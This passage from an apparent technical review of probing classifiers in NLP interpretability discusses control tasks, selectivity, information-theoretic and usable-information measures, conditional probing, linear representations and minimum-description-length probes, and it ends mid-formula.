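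The results for heads are less reassuring. Without dropout, the MLP did better on the random rules than on real grammar, and the bilinear probe's selectivity was only 6.6. (One sentence of the paper gives it as 16.7, which is the figure with dropout.) Selectivities for heads and tags can't be compared directly, because one of three rules is easier to remember or guess than one of 45 tags. The MLP also beat the bilinear probe by 3.3 points on real heads, and Hewitt and Liang thought this might be because ELMo holds some information about sentence structure that a bilinear probe cannot extract. In that case, an MLP could be the right probe once a researcher has limited how much it can memorize.

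Dropout, the most popular restraint at the time, switches off a random selection of inputs or hidden units at each training step. It helped the bilinear probe but slightly raised the MLP's control accuracy on random tags. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 worked much better for tags, lowering control accuracy by 12.2 points and real accuracy by 0.1. For heads, the most useful restraint was weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

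Hewitt and Liang also trained probes on only 4,000 or 400 sentences, expecting that learning a general rule would take fewer examples than memorizing arbitrary tags. This raised selectivity for part-of-speech tagging with little loss of real accuracy, but for predicting syntactic heads it lowered real accuracy too much. Some of the gain in selectivity comes from how it is measured, because with fewer training sentences, more of the test words are new to the probe, and it can only guess their control tags, however well it can memorize.

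The table also allows a comparison that Hewitt and Liang did not dwell on, between a linear probe of rank 10 and an MLP with 10 hidden units. The linear probe reduces the representation to ten weighted sums and computes the scores of the 45 tags from them. The MLP does the same, except that it sets negative sums to zero before computing the scores. The two probes have almost the same number of weights, but control accuracy is 64.0 for the linear probe and 80.6 for the MLP. So a probe's capacity to memorise depends on its form as well as its size, which is a better argument for linear probes than their small number of weights.

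The linear probes and MLPs also made different mistakes. Hewitt and Liang trained ten of each on the real tags and compared their errors by hand. The MLPs were better at telling adjectives from nouns that modify other nouns. But they often labeled singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in a company's name, as plural, which the linear probes did much less. Hewitt and Liang suspected that the MLPs were combining two separate signals, one for names and one for plural endings, into a distinction that ELMo may not encode. They did not test this hypothesis.

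### When ELMo's layers change places

Accuracy and selectivity rank ELMo's first and second layers in opposite orders for part-of-speech tagging. Several earlier groups had found that probes were more accurate on the first layer, which suggested that it represents parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang found the same small lead, with a linear probe scoring 97.2 on the first layer and 96.6 on the second, but selectivity was 26.0 on the first layer and 31.4 on the second. With an MLP probe, accuracy fell from 97.3 on the first layer to 97.0 on the second, while selectivity rose from 4.5 to 8.8.

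The reversal comes entirely from the control task. Between the first layer and the second, the linear probe's accuracy fell by 0.6 points on real tags and 6.0 on random ones. Random tags depend only on the word, so the larger drop is probably because words are harder to recognise from the second layer, which is further from the input. Hewitt and Liang suggest that this also explains the first layer's lead on real tags, since a probe there can more easily use the word's identity as a clue.

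This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it. A layer can become more selective just by encoding the identity of words less clearly, without representing grammar any better. *Designing and Interpreting Probes* concludes that the result "merely reopens the question" of which layer represents parts of speech better.

Hewitt and Liang say the second layer is consistently more selective than the first across all their probes, but their figures for heads include an exception. With the bilinear probe, selectivity fell from 6.7 in the first layer to 6.2 in the second, and accuracy fell from 89.7 to 84.5. With an MLP, selectivity rose from −1.0 to 1.4 while accuracy fell from 92.5 to 89.5. The second layer therefore has lower accuracy but higher selectivity in three of the four comparisons.

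### Does control accuracy belong to the probe?

Hewitt and Liang wrote that, by design, only the probe itself can learn a control task. This seems to imply that control accuracy measures only the probe, and so should stay about the same when the representations change. Li, Cotterell and Sachan tested this in *Probing via Prompting* (2022). They built a control task for part-of-speech tags and ran it on the language model GPT-2 and on a copy with its weights reset to random values. An MLP probe's control accuracy was 69.6 per cent on GPT-2 and 45.7 per cent on the random copy, while a linear probe's fell from 48.8 to 35.8 per cent.

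They had noticed the problem because their own method got a strange result on control tasks. Instead of training a separate classifier, they trained a short prefix for GPT-2's input that led the model itself to output the tag. This method had the lowest selectivity of the three, at 19.8 points against 24.4 for the MLP and 40.8 for the linear probe. Yet on the randomised model it learned almost nothing about real tags, while both probes learned a good deal.

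The experiment shows that control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe. The random tags are not stored in the network, but the probe must identify a word before it can assign the word's tag, and some representations make this easier than others. Hewitt and Liang's own account of ELMo's layers relies on this difference. Control accuracy therefore depends on both how easily the probe can identify words from the representation and how many arbitrary tags it can store. It is still useful for comparing two probes on one layer, because both probes start from the same representation. In a comparison of two layers or two networks, both factors can vary.

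The network seems to matter more in some cases than in others. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) ran control tasks on two sizes of the language model Pythia at 19 points in training, from the first step to step 143,000. The control scores changed very little over that period compared with the scores on real tasks. For many tasks, including part-of-speech tagging, selectivity followed almost the same curve as accuracy, shifted down. Because a network is nearly random after one training step, the small change in control scores contrasts with the large drop that Li and colleagues saw. The two groups used different models, layers and probe training, any of which might explain the difference.

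### Random labels or altered representations?

A more radical objection is that the question makes no sense. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) called the choice between "the representation encodes it" and "the probe learned it" a false dichotomy. They treated the goal of probing as estimating mutual information, and for that purpose a probe that learns the task better is a better probe.

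Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the dichotomy with a formula for the probe's cross-entropy:

cross-entropy = H(Y) − I(h;Y) + KL(p‖q).

The first two terms together are the conditional entropy H(Y|h), the uncertainty about the label that remains once the representation is known. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's label probabilities q are from the true probabilities p given the representation, and is zero only if they match. According to Zhu and Rudzicz, cross-entropy can be low either because the representation contains a lot of information about the label or because the probe has learned the task well, which makes the last term small.

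A probe's cross-entropy loss is the sum of the conditional entropy of the labels given the representation and the divergence of the probe's predictions from the true conditional distribution. Neither term can be negative, so the loss is low only if both are low. A single very good score therefore requires both an informative representation and a well-fitted probe. But when a researcher compares two layers, one may score better either because it holds more information or because the probe happened to fit it better.

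Measuring mutual information does not address Hewitt and Liang's concern about which information the probe uses. If a probe identifies the word "table" and outputs the word's usual tag from memory, it is still using information that the representation holds, so that information counts towards the mutual information.

Zhu and Rudzicz argued that two kinds of control are equivalent. Hewitt and Liang randomise the labels, while Pimentel and colleagues alter the representations, for instance by replacing each vector with one that depends only on the word, not the sentence. Zhu and Rudzicz derived the error in each method's estimate of information and found the two errors equal apart from terms they considered irrelevant.

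Their proof assumes that the random labels are independent of the representations, as pure noise would be. But in Hewitt and Liang's control task, the word determines the label, and a probe can recognise the word from the representation. If the labels were independent of the representations, no probe could beat chance on the test sentences, yet the linear probe reached 71.2 per cent. The proof therefore does not apply to control tasks as Hewitt and Liang built them.

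The experiments do not support the equivalence of the two kinds of control either. Zhu and Rudzicz used a multilingual version of the language model BERT to rank more than 10,000 probe settings by each criterion. They then measured how well the rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The agreement was 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish. They call this high agreement because switching from accuracy to cross-entropy within one kind of control gives equally low figures, between 0.06 and 0.18. The more natural reading is that none of these criteria can replace another. In practice, though, both kinds of control mostly favoured small probes with a little weight decay.

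### How researchers use control tasks now

Control tasks remain a standard part of probing, but many recent versions leave out the feature that made the original version work. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs. Similarly, *Does My Representation Capture X?* (Ferreira, Rozanova and colleagues, 2021) presents a probing toolkit that gives each example a random label unless the user supplies a control task.

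Hewitt and Liang's control task gives each word a fixed random label, so a probe can memorise the label in training and reuse it when the word recurs in the test set. If every example gets its own random label instead, the training labels carry no information about the test labels, and any probe, however expressive, will score at chance on new examples. Subtracting this control score from the score on the real task then removes only the chance level, so the resulting "selectivity" does not measure the probe's capacity to memorise.

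Such a control can still reveal faults, such as test examples that have leaked into the training set. In *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers*, Kim and Kim (2026) report as a sanity check that their random-label probe never exceeded 26.4 per cent on a task where chance is 25. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles the labels between sequences. On a task with two possible answers, its control probes stay within 0.2 points of 50 per cent, while the real probes score almost 100.

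In *Cosine Misleads*, Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026) draw a stronger conclusion than this control allows. They probed a model that answers multiple-choice questions about images, and as the control they assigned a random letter from A to D to each of 191 questions. Selectivity was above 25 points where the model produces its answer, and they conclude that the probe's capacity cannot be the only explanation. But each question occurs only once, so capacity could not have helped on the control task. The random letters were also evenly distributed, whereas the correct answer was A for 71 of the questions. A probe that always answered A would score 37 per cent on the real task and about 25 per cent on the control, a selectivity of about 12 points. Hewitt and Liang avoided this problem by drawing random tags with the same frequencies as the real ones.

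*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) shows the benefit of matching the labels. It uses a control task to decide whether to accept an MLP probe's result. One task was to predict an object's typical colour from a language model's activations, and the probe was right if the correct word was among its ten highest-scoring guesses. In six models, the probes succeeded on 82 to 88 per cent of the test examples. With shuffled labels they succeeded on 88 to 99 per cent, so Nadaf rejected all six results. The task had only about eight colours, so a probe's ten guesses could include all of them whatever the object was. Nadaf also concludes that the activations hold no recoverable information about the colours of particular objects. This goes too far, because a test that a probe can pass without such information can't show whether the activations contain it.

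Negative selectivity needs similar caution. Wang and colleagues found it at every point in training for two grammatical properties, a word's distance from its head and its depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. Both depend more on the sentence than on the word, so they are harder for a probe to predict than random labels determined by the word alone. Yet selectivity for both rose steadily during training, as the models' representations made the properties easier to predict. For some other tasks, such as predicting how common a word is, Wang and colleagues split the data so that no word or word sequence appeared in both the training and the test sets. The control probes then did worse than a constant guess, which made selectivity higher than the score on the real task.

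Other researchers have adapted Hewitt and Liang's idea to different shortcuts. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a probe predicts whether an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to success when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which keeps the success rate there but removes any other link between states and labels. A probe that scores higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones must be distinguishing between states at the same position.

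A probe may not always be able to rely on memorisation. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) omits the control task for a probe that counts letters in words, arguing that the token's identity alone would give the probe no basis for the count. This argument holds only if the probe is tested on new words. The number of times a letter occurs in "banana" never changes, so a probe could memorise counts for its training words even more reliably than tags.

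Random labels measure how much a probe can memorise, but not how much memorising would help it on the real task. *Excess Separability* (2026) addresses this for probes meant to detect whether a model saw a set of test questions during training. It requires two comparisons, one with random labels and one with the best classifier researchers can build from superficial differences between the sets of questions.

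Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison for a probe that reads the beginning of a sentence and predicts whether the coming verb is singular or plural. Always choosing the more common answer gives 66.9 per cent accuracy. Using only the word just before the verb, and choosing the answer that most often followed it in the training data, gives 84.7 per cent. A probe on this task has to beat 84.7 per cent before its accuracy is evidence of more than memory for individual words.

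## Should a probe be simple or as strong as possible?

Control tasks treat memorising as a fault in a probe, so researchers who aim for high selectivity usually end up with simple probes. Pimentel and colleagues instead recommended using the most accurate probe available, however complex. They pointed out that the ideal solution to a control task needs no learned weights, only a look-up table that returns the tag a word had in the training sentences and guesses the most common tag for new words. Selectivity therefore penalises a probe for being good at looking things up. They saw no reason for this penalty, since people also learn much of a language by memorising words.

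### Why a stronger probe gives a better estimate

Their main argument is mathematical. Most probing papers ask informally how much information a representation holds about a property, and Pimentel and colleagues took this to mean the mutual information, I(h;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|h). Nobody can compute it directly, because H(Y|h) depends on p, the true probability of each label given the representation. A probe supplies an approximation q. Since −log₂ q equals −log₂ p + log₂(p/q), the probe's average cross-entropy, H_q(Y|h), is the sum of H(Y|h) and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as in Zhu and Rudzicz's formula. The divergence is never negative, because no set of predicted probabilities can do better on average than the true ones. Subtracting from H(Y) therefore gives

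I(h;Y) ≥ H(Y) − H_q(Y|h).

Every probe thus gives a lower bound on the mutual information, apart from sampling error in the test set. In English, for example, the part of speech of a word has an entropy of 3.61 bits, and the best probe on BERT had a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits, so BERT's vectors hold at least 3.38 bits about the part of speech. A weaker probe with a cross-entropy of 0.40 bits would show only that they hold at least 3.21 bits. Restricting the probe can loosen the bound but cannot tighten it.

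This is why they call the dichotomy false. The definition of mutual information already assumes an observer who knows the best possible rule for connecting vectors to labels, so a probe that learns a better rule estimates the mutual information more closely.

The argument is valid, but it implies that ELmo, measured by mutual information, completely "encodes" the random tags of a control task, even though Hewitt and Liang invented those tags after ELMo was trained. Each word has one fixed tag, so an observer who can identify the word from its vector and knows the list of tags can predict every tag perfectly. Few researchers studying what a network has learned about grammar want a measure that gives this result.

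### Does BERT know more than the sentence?

Pimentel and colleagues drew a still more awkward consequence themselves. Suppose that BERT never gives two words in context exactly the same vector. This is a mild assumption, because there are only countably many sentences and the space of vectors is continuous, so an exact coincidence would be extraordinarily unlikely. An observer with unlimited computing power could then work backwards from the vectors to the sentence S. By the data processing inequality, neither step can add information:

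I(S;Y) ≥ I(BERT(S);Y) ≥ I(S;Y).

The first and last quantities are the same, so all three are equal. BERT's vectors therefore hold exactly as much information about grammar as the plain sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that, on this definition, looking for syntax in the vectors is "nonsensical", because researchers know the answer in advance.

Later work supports the assumption. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that a decoder-only transformer (the usual design for models that generate text) almost surely gives different prompts different vectors at the last token. The proof treats activations as exact real numbers, which computers only approximate, but they found no two prompts with the same vector in billions of comparisons on six models. BERT has a different design, so the theorem doesn't cover it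 directly. For the models it does cover, the theorem holds both before and after training, so mutual information cannot distinguish a trained model from one with random weights.

Nikolaou and colleagues also recovered prompts in practice, with an algorithm that uses the vectors at every position in a layer. It tries possible first tokens, runs the model on each, and keeps the one whose vector matches. It then does the same for each later token. The vectors certainly contain the information, but the algorithm needs a copy of the model and many runs of it to recover the prompt, whereas a linear probe computes only one weighted sum per class.

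### Control functions

Pimentel and colleagues still wanted a baseline, and replaced control tasks with control functions. A control function c takes a representation and removes something from it. Theirs kept only the identity of the word. The gain is the difference in information,

G = I(h;Y) − I(c(h);Y) = H(Y|c(h)) − H(Y|h),

and it measures how much the context adds to the word. They used two versions. One replaced each BERT vector with the word's vector from fastText, a method that learns a single vector per word from a large collection of text. The other used a one-hot vector, which is just a serial number for the word in vector form.

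They tested multilingual BERT on two tasks in eleven languages. The tasks were predicting a word's part of speech and predicting its grammatical relation to its head, such as subject or object. For every estimate, they trained 50 MLP probes of different sizes and kept the one with the lowest cross-entropy on validation data. The table gives some of the results in bits.

| Task | Language | Entropy of the labels | Uncertainty left with BERT | With fastText | With one-hot vectors |
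|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| Part of speech | Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 1.15 |
| Part of speech | Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.88 |
| Part of speech | Tamil | 3.15 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 1.57 |
| Relation | English | 4.48 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.35 |
| Relation | Turkish | 3.95 | 1.12 | 1.17 | 2.01 |

For parts of speech, BERT had a positive gain over fastText in only five of the eleven languages. The largest gain, in Korean, was 0.27 bits, or 8.8 per cent of the labels' entropy. For grammatical relations, the gain was positive in every language, but the largest, in English, was only 12 per cent. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that BERT seems to encode little more about syntax than a simple baseline does.

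That conclusion depends on how one expresses the gain. The 12 per cent is a share of the total entropy, and knowing the word alone removes most of that entropy. In English, fastText left 1.00 bit of uncertainty, and BERT removed more than half of it. Compared with one-hot vectors, BERT gained between 7 and 34 per cent of the entropy in all eleven languages on both tasks.

More seriously, some of these numbers are impossible as values of mutual information. If BERT's vector identifies the word, the gain cannot be negative, yet the measured gain in Turkish was −0.13 bits. The probes had failed to reach the true conditional entropy with the training examples they had. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledged this and took it as a sign that the field needs a formal definition of ease of extraction.

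As long as fastText gives every word its own vector, both baselines identify the word and nothing else, so they hold the same mutual information about its tag. Yet the estimates for them differ by 1.10 bits in Tamil. A likely reason is that fastText gives similar vectors to words that behave alike, so a probe can make a good guess about a word that wasn't in its training data, which it can't do from a new serial number. Even the strongest probes, chosen to estimate mutual information, were therefore largely measuring how easy the vectors were to learn from.

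### Information for a limited observer

Alain and Bengio had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same inequality in 2016, that what matters is how accessible each layer makes the information, not how much of it there is.

The gap between the information a layer contains and what a linear probe can read from it was widest in one of their demonstrations. They took an untrained network with 32 layers of 128 units and fed it random inputs whose yes-or-no labels a linear classifier could predict perfectly. The probes' error rose from almost zero at the input towards 50 per cent, or chance, in the deepest layers. But every layer in this network is almost surely reversible, because a random square table of weights almost always has an inverse and the non-linear step halved negative values instead of setting them to zero. An observer with unlimited computing power could therefore recover the label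 at any depth. The mutual information stayed constant, even though the linear probes did little better than chance in the deepest layers.

A theory that covers both kinds of observer came from Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They let the observer use only functions from a chosen family V. The remaining uncertainty is then the lowest average cross-entropy that any member of the family can reach,

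H_V(Y|h) = min over f in V of E[−log₂ f(Y|h)],

and H_V(Y) is the same minimum for an observer who doesn't see h. (Strictly, each is an infimum, a value that the family may approach without reaching.) The usable information is the difference:

I_V(h→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|h).

The family must let the observer ignore h, so that seeing h can never make the observer's best predictions worse. Linear softmax classifiers meet this condition because a probe with W set to zero can still match the overall class frequencies through b. For this family, H_V(Y) is therefore the ordinary entropy H(Y).

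If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. If V contains only linear regressions with a fixed normal error, usable information is proportional to the variance that the regression explains. If V contains the linear softmax classifiers, H_V(Y|h) is the minimum loss L*_k, in bits, which a linear probe's loss estimates. In 2016, Alain and Bengio required their probes to be optimal or very nearly so, which matches the minimum in the definition.

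For linear probes, a single loss therefore gives a lower bound on two quantities at once:

I(h;Y) ≥ I_V(h→Y) ≥ H(Y) − H_q(Y|h).

The loss may be far below the mutual information, and nobody can tell how far. It is close to the usable information when the probe is fitted well, which is reasonable to expect of a linear probe with enough data because the fitting problem is convex. Xu and colleagues proved that, for families of limited complexity, the likely error of the estimate typically shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples, so four times the data halves it. No comparable guarantee exists for mutual information between high-dimensional variables, which is notoriously hard to estimate.

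Usable information does not obey the data processing inequality. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which has the same mutual information with its topic as the plain text. Decrypting the message creates usable information for any reader who cannot break the code. A network layer can likewise create usable information for a linear probe.

### The exclusive-or example

For example, let x₁ and x₂ be two independent bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the label Y be their exclusive-or, which is 1 if exactly one of the bits is 1 and 0 otherwise. Y is 1 half the time, so its entropy is 1 bit. The two inputs together determine Y, so the mutual information between them and Y is also 1 bit.

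A linear probe computes the score s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b and turns it into a probability that Y = 1. Its penalty is ℓ(s) = log₂(1 + eˢ) when Y = 0 and ℓ(−s) when Y = 1.

| x₁ | x₂ | Y | Score | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | b | ℓ(b) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ + b | ℓ(w₁ + w₂ + b) |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ + b | ℓ(−w₁ − b) |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ + b | ℓ(−w₂ − b) |

The four expressions in brackets in the last column add up to zero whatever the weights, so their average is zero. Because ℓ is convex, the average of the four penalties is therefore at least ℓ(0) = log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The probe reaches this minimum by setting all its weights to zero, which gives every case a probability of one half. So H_V(Y|x) is 1 bit, and the usable information is 1 − 1 = 0.

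Adding the product x₁x₂ as a third feature lets a linear probe compute the exclusive-or, which equals x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂. The probe can use the score k(x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ − ½), which is k/2 when Y is 1 and −k/2 when Y is 0. The penalty is then log₂(1 + e^(−k/2)) in every case, which is about 0.01 bits when k = 10 and approaches zero as k grows. The usable information therefore rises from 0 to 1 bit. The mutual information is still 1 bit, because the two inputs already determine their product.

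An MLP probe gets the full bit from the original two inputs, since two hidden units are enough to compute the missing feature. Both probes' results are correct, because what each one measures is defined partly by the probe itself. Critics had treated this dependence on the probe as contamination.

Accuracy can be misleading in this example. A linear rule that answers 1 unless both bits are 0 gets three of the four cases right, so a classifier in this family can be 75 per cent accurate although the usable information is zero. Accuracy and usable information can therefore rank representations differently, and only cross-entropy fits the theory.

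### Subtracting what the word already tells

A common practice is to probe a layer, probe a baseline such as the network's input vectors, and subtract the baseline's score from the layer's. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), who proposed a new method in *Conditional probing*, noticed that this can go wrong when the layer and the baseline hold different information. Suppose a layer gives the part of speech of ambiguous words, such as "run", and nothing for other words. Most words are not ambiguous, so the layer would score below the baseline, and the subtraction would suggest that it adds nothing, even though it supplies the information the baseline lacks.

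Their remedy is to give the baseline to both probes. One probe receives the baseline B together with the representation h, and the other receives B with zeros in place of h. The difference between their cross-entropies estimates the conditional usable information,

I_V(h→Y|B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B,h).

The layer then loses nothing for having discarded what B already supplies.

They used this to settle whether ELMo's first or second layer better represents parts of speech, a question that control tasks had reopened because the first layer had higher accuracy but lower selectivity. With linear probes and the ordinary subtraction, the first layer provided 0.20 bits beyond the input vectors and the second 0.16. With conditional probing, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20, which halved the first layer's lead. For a finer set of tags, the lead shrank from 0.04 bits to 0.01. Hewitt and Liang were therefore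 right that much of the first layer's lead came from word identity, but conditional probing did not reproduce the reversed ranking that selectivity had produced. For grammatical relations, the first layer kept a clearer lead, with 1.00 bit against 0.87.

In RoBERTa, an ordinary comparison suggested that information about parts of speech decays in the deeper layers. Conditional probing showed that only the portion already present in the input vectors decays. Conditional probing did not change the pattern across layers for sentiment or for names of people and places.

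Pimentel and colleagues had concluded that probing was not well grounded, because BERT's representation of a sentence has the same mutual information with a linguistic property as the sentence itself. Hewitt and colleagues accepted this equality but concluded that estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing.

### An observer with limited data

Pimentel himself soon revised the earlier position. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, objected that mutual information assumes an observer who already knows the true probabilities, whereas real probes learn from a limited number of examples. They replaced this observer with a Bayesian agent, which begins with prior beliefs about the probe's weights and updates them on a set of N labelled examples, d_N. Their measure is

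I_θ(h→Y|d_N) = H_θ(Y|d_N) − H_θ(Y|h,d_N),

where both terms are cross-entropies, so they score the agent's predictions against what really happens. With the priors they chose, the measure is zero when N is zero. As N grows, it approaches the mutual information if the agent's family of functions includes the truth, and the usable information for that family if it does not. What interested them was the path in between, since a representation that makes a property easy to extract should rise quickly.

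This measure can also be negative. For example, an agent might wrongly believe that two independent coins tend to match. After seeing one coin, the agent gives a probability of ⅔ to the same face on the other. Its average penalty is 1.085 bits, compared with 1 bit for an agent who ignores the first coin, so seeing the first coin is worth −0.085 bits.

Something similar happened in their experiments, where they trained probes on anywhere from a single example to whole collections of annotated sentences in four languages. With very few examples of grammatical relations in English, probes using the large vectors of BERT and its relatives overfitted and predicted worse than with no representation at all. The smaller fastText vectors helped even then. As the data grew, random word vectors slowly caught up with fastText, as they should if both hold the same mutual information.

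Pimentel and Cotterell wrote that restricting probes to linear ones "seems arbitrary", and proposed limiting the data instead. But they also had to choose a prior and a family of MLPs for their Bayesian agent. Their prior was a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 on each weight, and a different prior would give a different curve. They couldn't do exact Bayesian updating for these probes, so they approximated it with ordinary training and weight decay.

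### Why this family and not another?

Usable information makes the dependence on the probe family explicit but gives no reason to prefer one family. Hewitt and colleagues describe the family as a hypothesis about how the network encodes a property. They say researchers should choose it for reasons outside the theory, and they deliberately avoid naming a correct one. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), neuroscientists who fit linear maps to brain recordings have heard both that these maps are too permissive and that they are needlessly restrictive.

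The original reason for using linear probes was that a classifier's last step is linear. This is a good reason at the last layer, but at earlier layers the next component to use the representation may be quite different. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposes that a probe should have the same form as the component that receives the representation, so that it measures how much that component could extract. A linear probe on the last layer is one case of this rule.

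They applied the rule to attention heads, the parts of a transformer that let the vector of one word draw on the vectors of others. A head multiplies each word's vector by two tables of weights, compares the results for every pair of words, and turns the comparisons into probabilities with a softmax. The probe did the same with new tables, trained to reconstruct the sentence's grammatical tree. The researchers estimated that an English sentence holds 31.2 bits about its tree on average. The probe extracted 28.0 bits, or 90 per cent, from BERT's seventh layer. A more restricted probe of a kind common in earlier work, which used one table for both roles, extracted only about 23. An attention head could therefore get more out of these vectors than the simpler probes had suggested. But the researchers found that none of BERT's actual heads computed weights that closely resembled the trees.

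This is the best-motivated answer so far for questions about what a network could do with its own representations. It still doesn't determine one probe family, because several components usually use the same layer, and a property may become usable only after two or three more steps.

Many researchers now justify linear probes with a different argument, the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent features as directions in activation space. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) found 612 papers that used the term by the end of 2025, a large share of which assume the hypothesis to justify linear tools. This risks circularity, because successful linear probes are also a main source of evidence for the hypothesis. Lee and colleagues reviewed mathematical results that support the hypothesis, but these apply only to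 the last layer. They argue that a claim of linearity has a definite meaning only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset.

A network trained on records of the board game Othello shows how much the choice of feature matters. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone were only 62 to 75 per cent accurate, which looked like evidence for a non-linear representation. When researchers instead trained linear probes to predict whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy reached 99 per cent. The two labellings are related by an exclusive-or, since a stone's colour depends on both whose stone it is and which colour is about to move. The first probes failed because the network didn't represent stones by colour.

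Some properties are not represented linearly. The survey lists a recurrent network that stores a token's position in concentric layers, like an onion, and language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. Only the layers are a real obstacle to a linear probe. A straight line can separate any one of seven points on a circle from the rest, but no straight line can separate an inner ring from an outer one.

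A network could store features as directions but pack them too tightly for a linear probe to separate. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) considers a network that adds up one vector for each feature active in a text. The number of dimensions it needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of active features if any efficient method may be used to recover them, but roughly with the square of that number if the method must be linear.

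Removing the restriction altogether also causes problems. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied methods that match a network's activations to the steps of a proposed algorithm. They proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, almost any network matches any algorithm if the matching function can be as complex as one likes. A flexible matching function scored 100 per cent even on language models with random weights. It failed when the test sentences contained names it had not seen in training, so part of its success came from memorising. They advise deciding case by case, and write that the dispute over probe complexity "was never solved". *Parasite Features* (2026) finds the same trade-off within linear maps, where maps limited to rotations miss some meaningful representations, while more flexible ones raise the risk of spurious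 representations, such as a link that lets the gender of a subject control whether the verb is singular.

A company can use a linear probe to flag harmful requests from a language model's activations without a theory of how the model encodes information. The relevant quantity is the information a linear probe can use, because that probe is the classifier the company runs. If an MLP extracts more, the company can decide whether the improvement is worth the extra computation.

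## Can a score count the effort the probe makes?

Researchers who compare representations have to choose a probe family themselves, whereas a company running a linear monitor already has one. Many researchers, including Hewitt and Liang, had therefore restricted the probe by hand. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) proposed leaving the probe unrestricted and adding the effort it needs to learn to the score. In *mdl probes*, a blog post about the paper, Voita (2020) asked for a method that "does not require a human to tell it what to say".

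Their score is a description length, the number of bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the representations, including the bits that describe the probe.

### Alice, Bob and the online code

Alice has the representations of many words and the words' part-of-speech tags. Bob has only the representations, and Alice wants to send him the tags in as few bits as possible. If they already shared a trained probe, a tag that the probe gave probability p would take −log₂ p bits to send, so a tag with probability ½ would take 1 bit and a tag with probability ⅛ would take 3. The length of the whole message would be the probe's average cross-entropy times the number of tags.

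But Alice trained her probe on tags that Bob has not seen, so he can't reproduce it. If she didn't count the probe as part of the message, a probe that had memorised every tag would reduce the message length to zero bits. The online code, also called the prequential code, solves this without sending any weights.

1. Alice and Bob agree on the probe's design, its starting weights, the training procedure, the order of the words and where to cut them into blocks.
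2. Alice sends the first block of tags at a uniform cost of log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of possible tags.
3. Both train the probe on that block. They follow the same procedure, so they end up with identical weights.
4. Alice encodes the second block with this probe's probabilities, and Bob decodes it with his copy.
5. Both train again on everything sent so far, and they repeat the last two steps until Bob has all the tags.

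The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ Σⱼ log₂ pᵢ(yⱼ | hⱼ),

where tᵢ is the number of tags sent by the end of block i, pᵢ is the probe trained on those tags, and j runs over the words of the next block.

In this example, each of eight words has one of four possible tags, so a uniform code uses 2 bits per tag and 16 bits in all. The table compares tags that are easy to learn with ones that are hard to learn, and p is the probability the probe assigns to each correct tag.

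| Block | Words | Training words so far | p, easy tags | Bits | p, hard tags | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | ¼ | 4 | ¼ | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | ½ | 2 | ¼ | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 0.8 | 1.3 | ½ | 4 |
| Total | 8 | | | 7.3 | | 12 |

Suppose that, after training on all eight words, both probes give every correct tag a probability of 0.9. Their final losses are then identical, and encoding the eight tags with either finished probe would take 1.2 bits. Voita and Titov interpret the rest of the message as the bits needed to describe the probe, which is 6.1 bits for the easy tags and 10.8 for the hard ones.

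This interpretation needs some defence, because Alice's message encodes the tags but no weights. Blier and Ollivier applied the online code to deep networks in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018). They argued that the code contains a description of the network, because Bob can rebuild the network from the message. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) points out that this argument was only a heuristic, and proves a version of it for networks that end up fitting their training labels almost perfectly. For these networks, the number of extra bits is, on average, at least the number a suitable code would need to describe the trained weights.

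### Sending the probe itself

The variational code includes the probe's cost directly. Alice first sends the weights and then the tags. Exact weights would be very expensive, so she sends each one only as precisely as the task requires. Before training, Alice and Bob agree on a prior α over the weights, and training replaces it with a narrower distribution β. The total cost is

L = KL(β‖α) − E[Σ log₂ p_θ(yⱼ | hⱼ)],

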